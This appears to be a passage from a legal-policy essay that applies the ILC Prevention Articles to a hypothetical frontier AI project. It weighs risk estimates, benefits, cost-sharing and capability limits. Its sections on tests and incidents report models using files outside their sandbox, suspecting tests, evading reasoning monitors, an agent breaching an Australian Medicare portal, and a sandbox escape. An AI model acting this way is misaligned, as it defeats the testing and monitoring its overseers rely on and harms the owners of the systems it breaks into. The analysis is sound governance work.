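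*Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1941), in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards, opens with the convention that set up the arbitration. In it, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932. The two governments asked a tribunal whether the smelter should stop causing damage and what "measures or régime" it should adopt, but not whether it should close. They also asked the tribunal to consider their desire for a solution "just to all parties concerned".

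In 1938 the tribunal still thought it had too little data for a permanent ruling, so it imposed a temporary regime while technical consultants studied the smelter and the weather. Its final decision, in 1941, required the smelter to refrain from causing any fume damage in Washington but let it keep running under controls. Its emission limits depended on the wind, the turbulence of the air, the time of day and the season. Instruments measured the sulfur dioxide, and if readings rose too high in the growing season while the wind was unfavorable, the smelter had to cut its emissions or, in the worst conditions, shut down until the air cleared. If damage occurred anyway, Canada would owe compensation.

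The tribunal tried to protect both industry and farming by balancing their interests in the design of the controls. It did not set an amount of damage that Washington's farmers should accept for the sake of Canadian zinc.

A comparable arrangement for State A's project might set limits on what a model may do in safety tests, give State B's experts access to the results, and require a halt when a model crosses a limit. Parts of this would probably work. But the Trail regime depended on years of moderate damage from the smelter, which showed the consultants how the fumes traveled. Operators could also see a bad reading in time to turn the furnaces down. Because State A's project has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, State A cannot find the safe limit by exceeding it a few times.

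### Proportionality, fair balance and cost-benefit analysis

Lawyers and economists use several similar-sounding tests. One is proportionality, which human rights courts apply when a government has interfered with a right. The government must show that it had a legitimate aim, that the measure helped to achieve it, that nothing less intrusive would have worked, and that the gain justified the intrusion. Under Article 9, neither state starts with the burden of proof, and the states weigh the interests themselves. State B is therefore worse off than a claimant in a human rights court, because State A does not have to prove that the danger is necessary.

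The Commission also used "proportional" in a narrower sense, for its rule that a state owes more care when the hazard is greater. The project's profits are relevant to the balance under Article 10, but a large profit does not reduce the hazard.

The European Court of Human Rights often asks whether a government has struck a "fair balance" between an individual and the community. In *Hatton v. United Kingdom* (2003), people living near Heathrow complained that night flights disturbed their sleep. The Court accepted that Britain could weigh this against the flights' value to the national economy. The residents belonged to the community that gained from the flights, and they could vote against the government that allowed the flights. When State A develops AI that puts State B at risk, State B's people can't vote in State A, and most of the gain goes to people elsewhere.

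An equitable balance of interests most closely resembles cost-benefit analysis, and the Commission wrote that the Article 10 factors let the parties "compare the costs and benefits". An economist would normally add up everyone's gains and losses in money. If an irrigation scheme is worth $100 million to an upstream state and costs the downstream state $60 million, the total is positive and the scheme passes, even if the downstream state gets nothing. In consultations about an equitable balance, the two governments would also have to discuss how to reduce the $60 million loss, who should pay for that, and whether another design would work. The Commission described some of the comparisons as qualitative as well as quantitative, so not everything needs a price. But a balancing of interests can still leave a state with an uncompensated loss, as it did Kansas.

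### Sharing a danger instead of a river

When two states share a river, balancing their interests is almost unavoidable, because both have a right to the water and the law must divide what they can't both consume. State A and State B have nothing to divide, since State B has no legal claim to State A's model and State A has no claim to any part of State B's safety.

State A could object that State B's incomes would rise by 10 percent and that State A could offer more, as France did with its reserve for dry years. It might offer cheap access to the model, a share of the revenue or help with defenses against pandemics. Such offers belong in the consultations, and State B might well accept some. But France offered water to people who were worried about water, whereas cheap access to a model does not replace what State B stands to lose, and State B did not ask to make the exchange.

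*Trail Smelter* shows that balancing does not require a shared resource, since Washington's farmers had no share in the smelter. But the tribunal ordered the smelter to stop causing damage, which is easier to justify to the farmers than a ruling that the smelter's benefits outweighed their losses. When there is no resource to divide, there is much less reason to read "equitable" as permitting State A to cause some amount of harm.

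The river comparison works better between the United States and China. Both host frontier AI, gain from it, and are exposed to each other's mistakes, so one could accept limits in return for the same limits on the other. A country that hosts no frontier AI cannot offer such limits in exchange.

### When nearly every state is affected

The Commission assumed that the activities it was considering would mostly "involve a few States". The UN has 193 members, so 192 other governments could request consultations with State A, and any of them could ask for different precautions.

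The number of affected States strengthens the case against a veto. Requiring Spain's consent was too much for a dam, and requiring the consent of 192 governments would stop almost any project, with some governments refusing for reasons unrelated to safety. But the number also weakens each affected State's position, because State A can disregard one small country among many more easily than a neighbor that shares a river with it.

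Separate consultations could also distort the balance. Suppose a project is worth 100 units to State A and imposes an expected loss of 10 units on each of 50 other states. In each consultation, State A could argue that its gain is ten times the other state's loss. It would be counting the same benefit 50 times, although the combined loss is 500 units, five times its gain. The wording of the Articles supports a single comparison, since Article 2 defines the affected State as "the State or States" at risk. On a fair reading, State A must weigh its benefits against the danger to all of them together.

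The Articles set out only part of a procedure for this. Under Article 4, states must seek help from competent international organizations where necessary, and the Commission suggested that information of concern to many states could pass through them. No organization has this role for AI. The General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 that is open to all UN members, but it is a forum for general discussion, not for negotiating the safeguards on a particular model.

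Sharing information would be harder than in a dispute over a dam. France could send Spain its engineering plans without making the lake more dangerous. If State A sent 192 governments everything it knew about how its model might help someone build a bioweapon, it could increase the risk it was consulting them about. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or its industrial secrets, but requires it to cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. For frontier AI, that exception could cover much of what State B needs to know, unless the states agreed on a small body of inspectors trusted by both the laboratories and the affected states.

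## Weighing the risk abroad against the benefits at home

When State A and State B consult about the project, Article 10 of the Prevention Articles lists six factors for them to discuss. Factor (a) is the danger to State B and what can be done about it. Factor (b) is the project's importance to State A, and factor (c) is damage to the environment. The other three concern costs, alternatives and safety standards.

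The six factors are only examples, since the states must take into account "all relevant factors and circumstances". The International Law Commission gave no factor priority or fixed weight, because a factor that decides one case may hardly matter in another. In a report that the United Nations published in 1993, Julio Barboza, then the rapporteur, used an earlier draft under which states "may" consider the factors but need not. Barboza recalled feeling "a certain lack of enthusiasm" about putting them into a legal text, because they were guidelines and not real rules.

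But Barboza thought the list could help in judging whether a state had negotiated in good faith, and it probably still can. State B would struggle to prove that State A gave the danger too little weight, but could much more easily show that State A refused to discuss it.

### How experts estimate the risk

Under factor (a), the states compare "the degree of risk of significant transboundary harm" with the means available to prevent the harm, minimize the risk or repair the damage. A serious risk can therefore be tolerable if good safeguards exist or if the damage would be easy to repair.

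For a chemical plant, engineers can estimate the degree of risk partly from past accidents. There has been no AI catastrophe to learn from, so the estimates come from asking people. The newest are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026. The institute questioned a standing panel that began with 339 experts, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. The median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

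| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Some respondents doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10 percent threshold, because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act first.

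A median estimate of AI risk can hide wide disagreement. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, with answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent. It also reports that the audience of an event at Harvard, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a mean estimate of about 50 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, so their answers are a poor guide to expert opinion, but the gap illustrates how much a survey's result depends on whom it reaches.

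*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' answers vary far less than the researchers' answers, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since the models were presumably trained on much of the same text.

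In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about AI risks over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their estimates after reading each other's reasons. On average, they gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, would lead to catastrophic harm if nobody took additional precautions.

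That figure is higher partly because the threshold is much lower. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or if it was something intangible, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. State B could not use the whole figure in its consultations, because the Prevention Articles cover only physical consequences that harm persons, property or the environment.

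None of these estimates is for a single project. The 10 percent figure covers all the world's AI until 2100, and a government could use this to make its own contribution look small. Suppose that the 10 percent came from 20 equally dangerous and independent projects. Each would then carry a risk of only about half a percent:

1 − 0.9^(1/20) ≈ 0.005

With 20 AI projects under way, each State of origin could call its own project fairly safe even though the world faced a one in ten chance of disaster. State A probably can't escape its duty of prevention by pointing to the other 19 projects, because the International Court of Justice has applied that duty to greenhouse gases, which come from many countries.

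The difference in risk between slow and rapid progress is more useful for State A's decision, because a frontier project aims for rapid progress. Respondents estimated that the risk by 2100 would be 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. This is still a rough guide, because they were comparing two imagined worlds, not the effects of one government's choice.

State A's hypothetical 5 percent is high for one project by the standards of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but not outlandish for AI as a whole.

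### What tests of current models show

State A could reply that its laboratories' tests of their models are better evidence than opinion surveys. In November 2026 the American developer Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Some of the evidence came from tests in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, and State A should bring such results to the consultations.

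But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports the same problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of its alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, a pre-release version considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in such a test.

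OpenAI found something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra. Its safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Regulators have had this problem with cars. In 2015 American officials revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run more cleanly until it ended. The test instruments worked, but they didn't measure what the cars emitted on the road.

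Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves well only because it suspects a test. But suppose that some model misbehaved in 1 percent of cases when it suspected nothing and never misbehaved when it did. If it suspected a test 96 percent of the time, testers would see misbehavior in only 0.04 percent of cases:

0.04 × 1% = 0.04%

If the model didn't suspect a test in real use, its rate of misbehavior would be 25 times as high. State B therefore shouldn't accept a low rate of misbehavior in tests as proof of a low risk. It could ask State A how often the model seemed to suspect a test, whether the safeguards would hold if the model did misbehave, and what has gone wrong outside the tests.

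### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, so far, the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

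Australia would have difficulty calling the breach significant harm, because it had no known effect on anything like health, industry or property. But it does make the risk to other countries less hypothetical. An American company's system entered the Australian government's computers, and Australia had not agreed to take part in any experiment.

The delay in disclosing the breach is more worrying than the damage it caused. The breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not reveal it until late September. Albanese described it in a speech at the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by how slowly the company had disclosed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too, so OpenAI may not deserve all the blame.

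Under the Prevention Articles, the states concerned must exchange information relevant to prevention "in a timely manner" for as long as an activity continues. This duty falls on the US government, not OpenAI, so it helps Australia only if the US makes companies report such incidents quickly. If an agent had helped someone make a pathogen, a three-month delay could have been disastrous.

Experts expect worse incidents than this one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and the harm from either could easily cross a border.

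### Safeguards and repair

Factor (a) requires the states to consider what would reduce the risk as well as how great it is. Without additional precautions, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. With practical precautions, they put only five kinds above 10 percent. Those five included dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, which are among the most likely ways for AI to kill people in other countries.

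If known safeguards could reduce the danger of State A's project from 5 percent to 1 percent, factor (a) would count heavily against a plan that left them out. If no safeguard could reduce the danger, State A could not offer any way to lower the risk under factor (a), and State B would have a stronger argument against the project itself.

How a harm can be repaired depends on what kind of harm it is. Tran classifies risks by their complexity and by how quickly someone must respond. Private insurance works best when the victims are easy to identify and the losses are easy to measure. After a nuclear accident, governments may have to pay for losses beyond the insurers' limits. Tran argues that no single state could remedy a catastrophic AI harm, and looks for lessons in arrangements such as pooled compensation funds.

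If State A's AI shut down State B's power grid for a week, a fund of this kind could compensate State B for lost production and spoiled food, even if the responsible company went bankrupt. But it could not repair the harm if everyone in State B were dead. The fund therefore does not help State A justify the risk of that outcome, and State B's protection depends entirely on prevention.

### What the project is worth to State A

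Under factor (b), the importance of the activity, the states compare State A's "overall advantages of a social, economic and technical character" with the "potential harm" to State B. The gains from AI that researchers have measured so far are much smaller than a tenfold rise in incomes, though State A will want to count everything AI might ever do for it.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied about 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots should be useful. Workers who used them saved about 3 percent of their time, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or working hours.

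Newer tools have had larger effects on programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. Another study suggests much of the extra code never reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

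Revenue is another measure of the benefits at home. OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is less than a fifth of 1 percent of American output. Revenue does not include the value users get from AI beyond what they pay, which may be large.

The tenfold rise is therefore a forecast, like the 5 percent risk. Both concern a model that doesn't exist yet, so State A can't fairly treat the income as certain while dismissing the risk as speculation. If the consultations include forecasts of enormous wealth, they should also include forecasts of catastrophe. Limiting them to observed effects would mean comparing modest productivity gains with incidents like the Medicare breach.

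State A could object that the benefits continue a trend economists can already see, whereas no AI has ever wiped out a population. That difference is real, but predicting a tenfold rise in incomes from a 3 percent saving in time also takes a long extrapolation, and the rise would depend on the same improvement in AI that worries the forecasters.

A project's "overall" advantages should be its benefits at home minus its harms there. Everyone in State A faces the same 5 percent chance of death as everyone in State B, so the project is worth less to State A than the rise in incomes suggests.

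The words "potential harm" also raise a difficulty. On a literal reading, State A must compare its gains with the death of everyone in State B, however unlikely that is, and hardly any ultra-hazardous activity would pass. A more natural approach is to discuss the probability under factor (a) and then consider both factors together. But the wording gives State B a good reason to object if State A multiplies the harm by a small probability and then discusses only the resulting figure.

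### Benefits that reach other states

Some of AI's benefits go to countries that build no frontier models. In a 2026 trial in Sierra Leone, students used an AI tutor based on Google's Gemini in sessions led by teachers. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that their math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in eight weeks, more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained the most. These results call for some caution because Google's own AI laboratory was reporting on a Google product. But the trial was randomized, so differences between the students who used the tutor and those who didn't are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

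Factor (b) refers only to advantages "for the State of origin", so under that wording the United States could count Google's profits but not what the students learned. The draft in the 1993 United Nations report also listed as a factor whether the interests of the states concerned were compatible with the general interests of the community as a whole, but the Commission dropped it, along with the factor on the affected State's benefits. The United States could still raise the trial as another relevant circumstance, and Sierra Leone might want to do so too.

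Counting these benefits is reasonable, because a government deciding whether to accept a risk will want to know what its people get in return. That government is also the one entitled to decide what the benefits are worth. The Arbitral Tribunal in *Lake Lanoux* held that only Spain could judge Spain's interests, and State A likewise cannot decide for State B that a 10 percent rise in incomes is enough.

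A benefit to one affected State doesn't compensate another. If children in Sierra Leone learn more math, that doesn't make Portugal safer or richer. State A could easily obscure this by presenting AI's benefits to "the world" as a single total, when each affected State is being asked to accept a danger to its own people.

The trial also used an existing model, so its results give good reason to bring today's models into more schools but little reason to build a more dangerous one. State A should show what its new project would offer State B that existing models could not.

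In the 1993 report, Barboza wrote that states normally permit a risky activity when its usefulness to the State of origin exceeds the harm, "and even more so if it is also useful to society". But he added that the State of origin must then restore the balance by minimizing the risk, making sure that someone pays for prevention, and compensating for any harm. On this view, State A must take precautions even if its project helps everyone.

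### Harm to the environment

Factor (c) makes the same comparison as factor (a), but for the environment, and refers to restoring the environment rather than repairing the harm. The Articles already define harm to include environmental damage, so the Commission could have left factor (c) out. It kept the factor separate to emphasize the importance of protecting the environment.

In its commentary on factor (c), the Commission cited Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. State B could argue that the same reasoning applies to the danger to its people, because the Commission also called for caution under scientific uncertainty when it explained the general duty in Article 3.

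The main environmental concern with AI is the data centers that train and run the models. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* examines 247 projects that companies announced between 2018 and 2025. It estimates that the projects shift 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and 1.78 billion liters of water use across borders in their first year, and concludes that this meets the threshold for "appreciable harm".

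That conclusion is doubtful, because the Articles require the harm to be "significant". The carbon dioxide is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the world's annual emissions. The water, spread across 247 projects, is less than a tenth of what France guaranteed to send Spain each year in the Lake Lanoux dispute. A large data center on a small river shared by two dry countries could still do significant harm, so the location matters more than the total.

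These problems are also much easier to fix than the risk of a catastrophe. The paper estimates that constant carbon-free power, better cooling and charges at the border could halve both emissions and water use. State A should take these steps, but a clean data center could still be used to train a model that kills everyone. State B therefore shouldn't accept good environmental results as a substitute for safety.

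### When the factors point in different directions

Suppose that new safeguards reduce the chance of State A's project killing everyone in State B from 5 percent to one in a million. If State B has 10 million people, the expected number of deaths is ten:

0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10

State A would emphasize the degree of risk, which is now tiny, while State B would emphasize that the potential harm is as large as ever and that nobody could repair it. The Articles don't settle which of them is right.

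A chemical plant that is certain to kill ten people in State B has the same expected number of deaths as the AI project. But State B would survive the plant, and State A could compensate the victims' families. On the other hand, the AI project will almost certainly kill nobody, and many people would prefer it for that reason.

More importantly, State A could not know that the risk was one in a million. No current test could reliably distinguish that from a risk of one in ten thousand, at which the expected number of deaths would be 1,000. State B therefore has good reason to ask how State A arrived at its estimate before agreeing to treat the danger as negligible.

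The benefits also raise a difficulty, because the wording of factor (b) counts only State A's advantages. Suppose that incomes still rise tenfold in State A, but State B now gets nothing. Factor (b) would still treat the project as equally important. A project that doubled incomes in both states would count as less important, although State B would greatly prefer it. The states can correct this by treating State B's share of the benefits as another relevant factor, and State B should insist that they do.

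State A's gain and State B's possible loss also have no common unit, unlike in *Donauversinkung*, where both sides wanted the same water. A larger gain for State A doesn't reduce State B's loss or make it less likely.

A larger gain makes it harder for State A to claim that it can't afford precautions. If the project will make its people ten times as rich, State A can spend an enormous amount on safety and still come out far ahead. State B could therefore reasonably ask for precautions that would bankrupt an ordinary factory.

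## Weighing costs, alternatives and the neighbor's own standards

State A may object that such precautions cost too much, or that State B would never impose them on its own companies. The last three factors in Article 10 deal with these objections and with who pays. Factor (d) is how far each state is prepared to share the costs of prevention. Factor (e) is whether the project can bear those costs, and whether another approach could get similar results. Factor (f) is the safety standard that State B and other countries apply to comparable activities.

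### Who pays for prevention

Negotiations over costs start from the presumption that State A and its laboratories pay. The International Law Commission expected the operator of an activity to bear the costs of prevention, and the State of origin to pay for regulation and monitoring. An affected State usually contributes only when it wants more protection than the State of origin is required to provide. If State B contributes, it can reasonably expect State A to choose a more expensive and more effective safeguard.

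The Commission linked this to the polluter-pays principle, under which whoever causes pollution should bear its cost. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, introduced the principle in 1972, and the Rio Declaration included it in 1992. The reasoning is mainly economic. A factory that has to buy filters will include their cost in its prices, while one that can send its fumes abroad for free will produce too much. Likewise, a laboratory that doesn't pay for safety will build riskier models than it otherwise would.

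The legal force of the polluter-pays principle is doubtful. In a draft commentary of June 2001, the Commission called its precise application to prevention "contested". The final commentary omits that remark, but governments have not always followed the principle. French potash mines in Alsace used to discharge salt into the Rhine, which the Netherlands needed for drinking water and greenhouses. Under a 1976 convention, the Netherlands agreed to pay 34 percent of the cost of reducing the discharges, while France and Germany paid 30 percent each and Switzerland 6 percent. The Commission cited this arrangement as one with elements of an equitable solution, although the country that suffered most paid the largest share. In 2004 an arbitral tribunal settling the convention's accounts declined to treat the principle as part of general international law.

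State B has a large stake in which precautions State A already owes. Suppose ordinary safeguards would reduce the project's risk from 5 percent to 1 percent, and another year of testing would reduce it to half a percent. State A might offer the extra year only if State B shares the cost. State B could reply that Article 3 already requires State A to reduce the risk to the lowest point, so a state as rich as State A owes the extra year too. Few precautions can be treated as optional when the danger is that everyone dies.

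A small drafting change also helps State B. The June 2001 draft said that an affected State's contribution should not distract from the "cost-effective measures" that the State of origin must take anyway. The final text says only "the measures", so State A can't use this passage to limit its own share to cost-effective ones.

State B might still want to pay if the work would not otherwise happen, but this could easily go wrong. If State A learns that its neighbors will pay for safeguards, it has a reason to leave safeguards out of its plan and wait for an offer. It is also hard to ensure that the money increases spending on safety, because a laboratory that receives $100 million from State B for safety research can move $100 million of its own from safety to making the model more capable. And each of the 192 affected States would benefit from a safer model whether or not it had contributed,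 so most would wait for another State to pay.

State B would do better to pay for something it controls. British taxpayers already fund the AI Security Institute, which tests American companies' models before release. This fits factor (d) fairly well, because an affected State pays for additional checks and gets its own evidence in return. But a poor country could not afford such an institute, and it would be perverse to expect State B to pay much for a project that raises its incomes by 10 percent and State A's tenfold.

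The polluter-pays principle requires more of companies than ordinary liability does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to be regulated and to remain liable for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses this proposal. But if a careful company has an accident, fault-based liability leaves the victims in State B to bear the loss. Under the polluter-pays principle, the company would have to pay for prevention whether or not it had done anything wrong.

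### When safeguards would make the project unprofitable

In its commentary on factor (e), the Commission wrote that preventive measures should not cost so much "as to make the activity economically non-viable". This limit is sensible for ordinary hazards. Suppose a paper mill earns $10 million a year and discolors a river. If the state downstream demands a filter that costs $50 million a year, it is in effect demanding that the mill close, and the Articles do not give it a veto over the mill's operation.

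The same sentence leads to an absurd result if it is applied literally to State A's project. If the only effective safeguard cost more than the project would earn, State A could leave it out and run the full 5 percent risk. The duty to be safe would then be weakest for the least profitable projects, and a laboratory that was already losing money could refuse to pay for any safeguard.

State A's argument that safeguards would make its project unprofitable doesn't have to be accepted. Economic viability is only part of one factor, and the Commission wanted states to assess it in light of the alternatives. If a safer version of the project would make money, it doesn't matter that the dangerous version would be unprofitable with safeguards.

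The sentence also conflicts with the polluter-pays principle. Suppose a project earns State A 100 units and costs 70 to run. Safeguards would cost another 40 and spare State B an expected loss of 50.

| | State A | State B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | +30 | −50 | −20 |
| With safeguards | −10 | 0 | −10 |

State A profits only if State B bears the danger without compensation. Once both states' losses are counted, the project isn't worth running with or without safeguards, and it would be strange to leave them out just to keep it going.

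State A should therefore read the sentence narrowly for catastrophic risks. It can choose the cheaper of two equally good safeguards and refuse an expensive one that achieves nothing. If it uses factor (e) to do less than Article 3 requires, it faces the objections that Britain and France raised while the Commission was drafting the list.

A precaution can set a company back against its competitors without ruining it. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). By November it was releasing new models again.

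### Slower development and narrower systems

Factor (e) also covers whether the activity could be moved elsewhere, done by other means, or replaced. The Commission's examples include switching to a different chemical or different equipment. A replacement should achieve the same or comparable results with "no risk, or lower risk". The June 2001 draft read "much lower risk", so the final wording makes it easier for State B to propose an alternative that is only somewhat safer.

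Moving the project would achieve little. A chemical plant can move away from the border, but a pathogen designed with State A's model would be just as dangerous wherever the data center stood. If the company moved to another country, that country would become the State of origin.

Slowing down is more promising, and people inside the industry have argued for it. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). If State A's chief scientist had written this, State B would raise it in the consultations.

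Amodei has proposed that after a company finishes training a new model, it wait for a period before developing even stronger AI with internal models capable of advancing the frontier. The delay is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can supervise it. An outsider would need some way to check that the company was observing the delay. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and verify such figures.

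A delay postpones State A's gains but does not cancel them, so the delay is hard to call economically non-viable unless a rival builds the system first. But it reduces the danger only if the laboratory uses the time to make the system safer. If State A waits two years and then launches the same model with the same safeguards, State B faces the same risk two years later.

State A could also build narrower systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which is valuable to biologists, but it can't run a company or break into a government website. Narrow systems can still be dangerous, because one that designs useful proteins might also design a toxin. State A could fairly object that even many narrow systems together wouldn't raise incomes tenfold.

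State B should then ask how much of the gain depends on the general system. If narrower systems could make State A five times as rich without the 5 percent risk, the general system adds only the increase from five times to ten times. State A should weigh that increase, not the whole tenfold rise, against the danger.

### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

A third option is to keep developing general systems but agree to limit how capable they become. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed this for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to keep building AI, not as a ban. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold,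 and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale:

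perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a guess among eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity is better.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when it practices tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan's figures, as given in the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss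 would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training in ways that made the loss look worse without making the model weaker. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

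The first objection is the most convincing because it is based on how actual models compare. Kaplan works for a competitor, and each company has an interest in a measure that would stop the other first. But Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than it may seem, since Kaplan says Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

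These additions would matter to State B. The instruments at Trail measured sulfur dioxide, the gas that was damaging the crops. Perplexity is a much less direct measure of harm, because it doesn't show whether a model would resist being shut down or help someone make a pathogen. A measure of how well a model evades monitoring is more direct.

State B would also want to know where the first limit would be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that crossed it. As Constantin points out, OpenAI's proposal includes none of these details. State A would have to put the limits into law or into the permits it grants, because a company's promise doesn't fulfill the government's duty.

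Even so, the exchange helps State B. OpenAI has separately called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". When leading developers say that limits are feasible, State A will find it hard to argue that it has no other way to carry out its project.

### What State B requires of its own companies

Under factor (f), the states consider the standards of prevention that State B applies to "the same or comparable activities", along with regional and international practice. This protects State A from demands that State B doesn't enforce at home. If State B lets its own laboratories release models without testing but insists that State A test for two years, State A may suspect that State B just wants time to catch up.

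The Commission explained the factor in more detail in its 1998 draft commentary. It wrote that demanding "a much higher standard of prevention" than the affected State has itself might generally be unreasonable, but that the factor "is not in itself conclusive", since a highly developed State of origin might have to apply its own stricter rules. The June 2001 draft kept both points, but the final commentary omits them.

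State A therefore can't cite the Commission's final text for a rule that State B may demand little more from State A than it requires at home. State B can't cite the text for the exception to that rule either, but it hardly needs to, because no factor in Article 10 is conclusive. The text only requires taking State B's standards into account. In its commentary on Article 3, the Commission also expected a State of origin to put "accepted international standards" into its own law and treated them as a necessary reference point, but no binding international standard exists for frontier AI.

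### European, American and Chinese rules

The European Union has the clearest legal powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. These duties also apply to American companies that sell in Europe.

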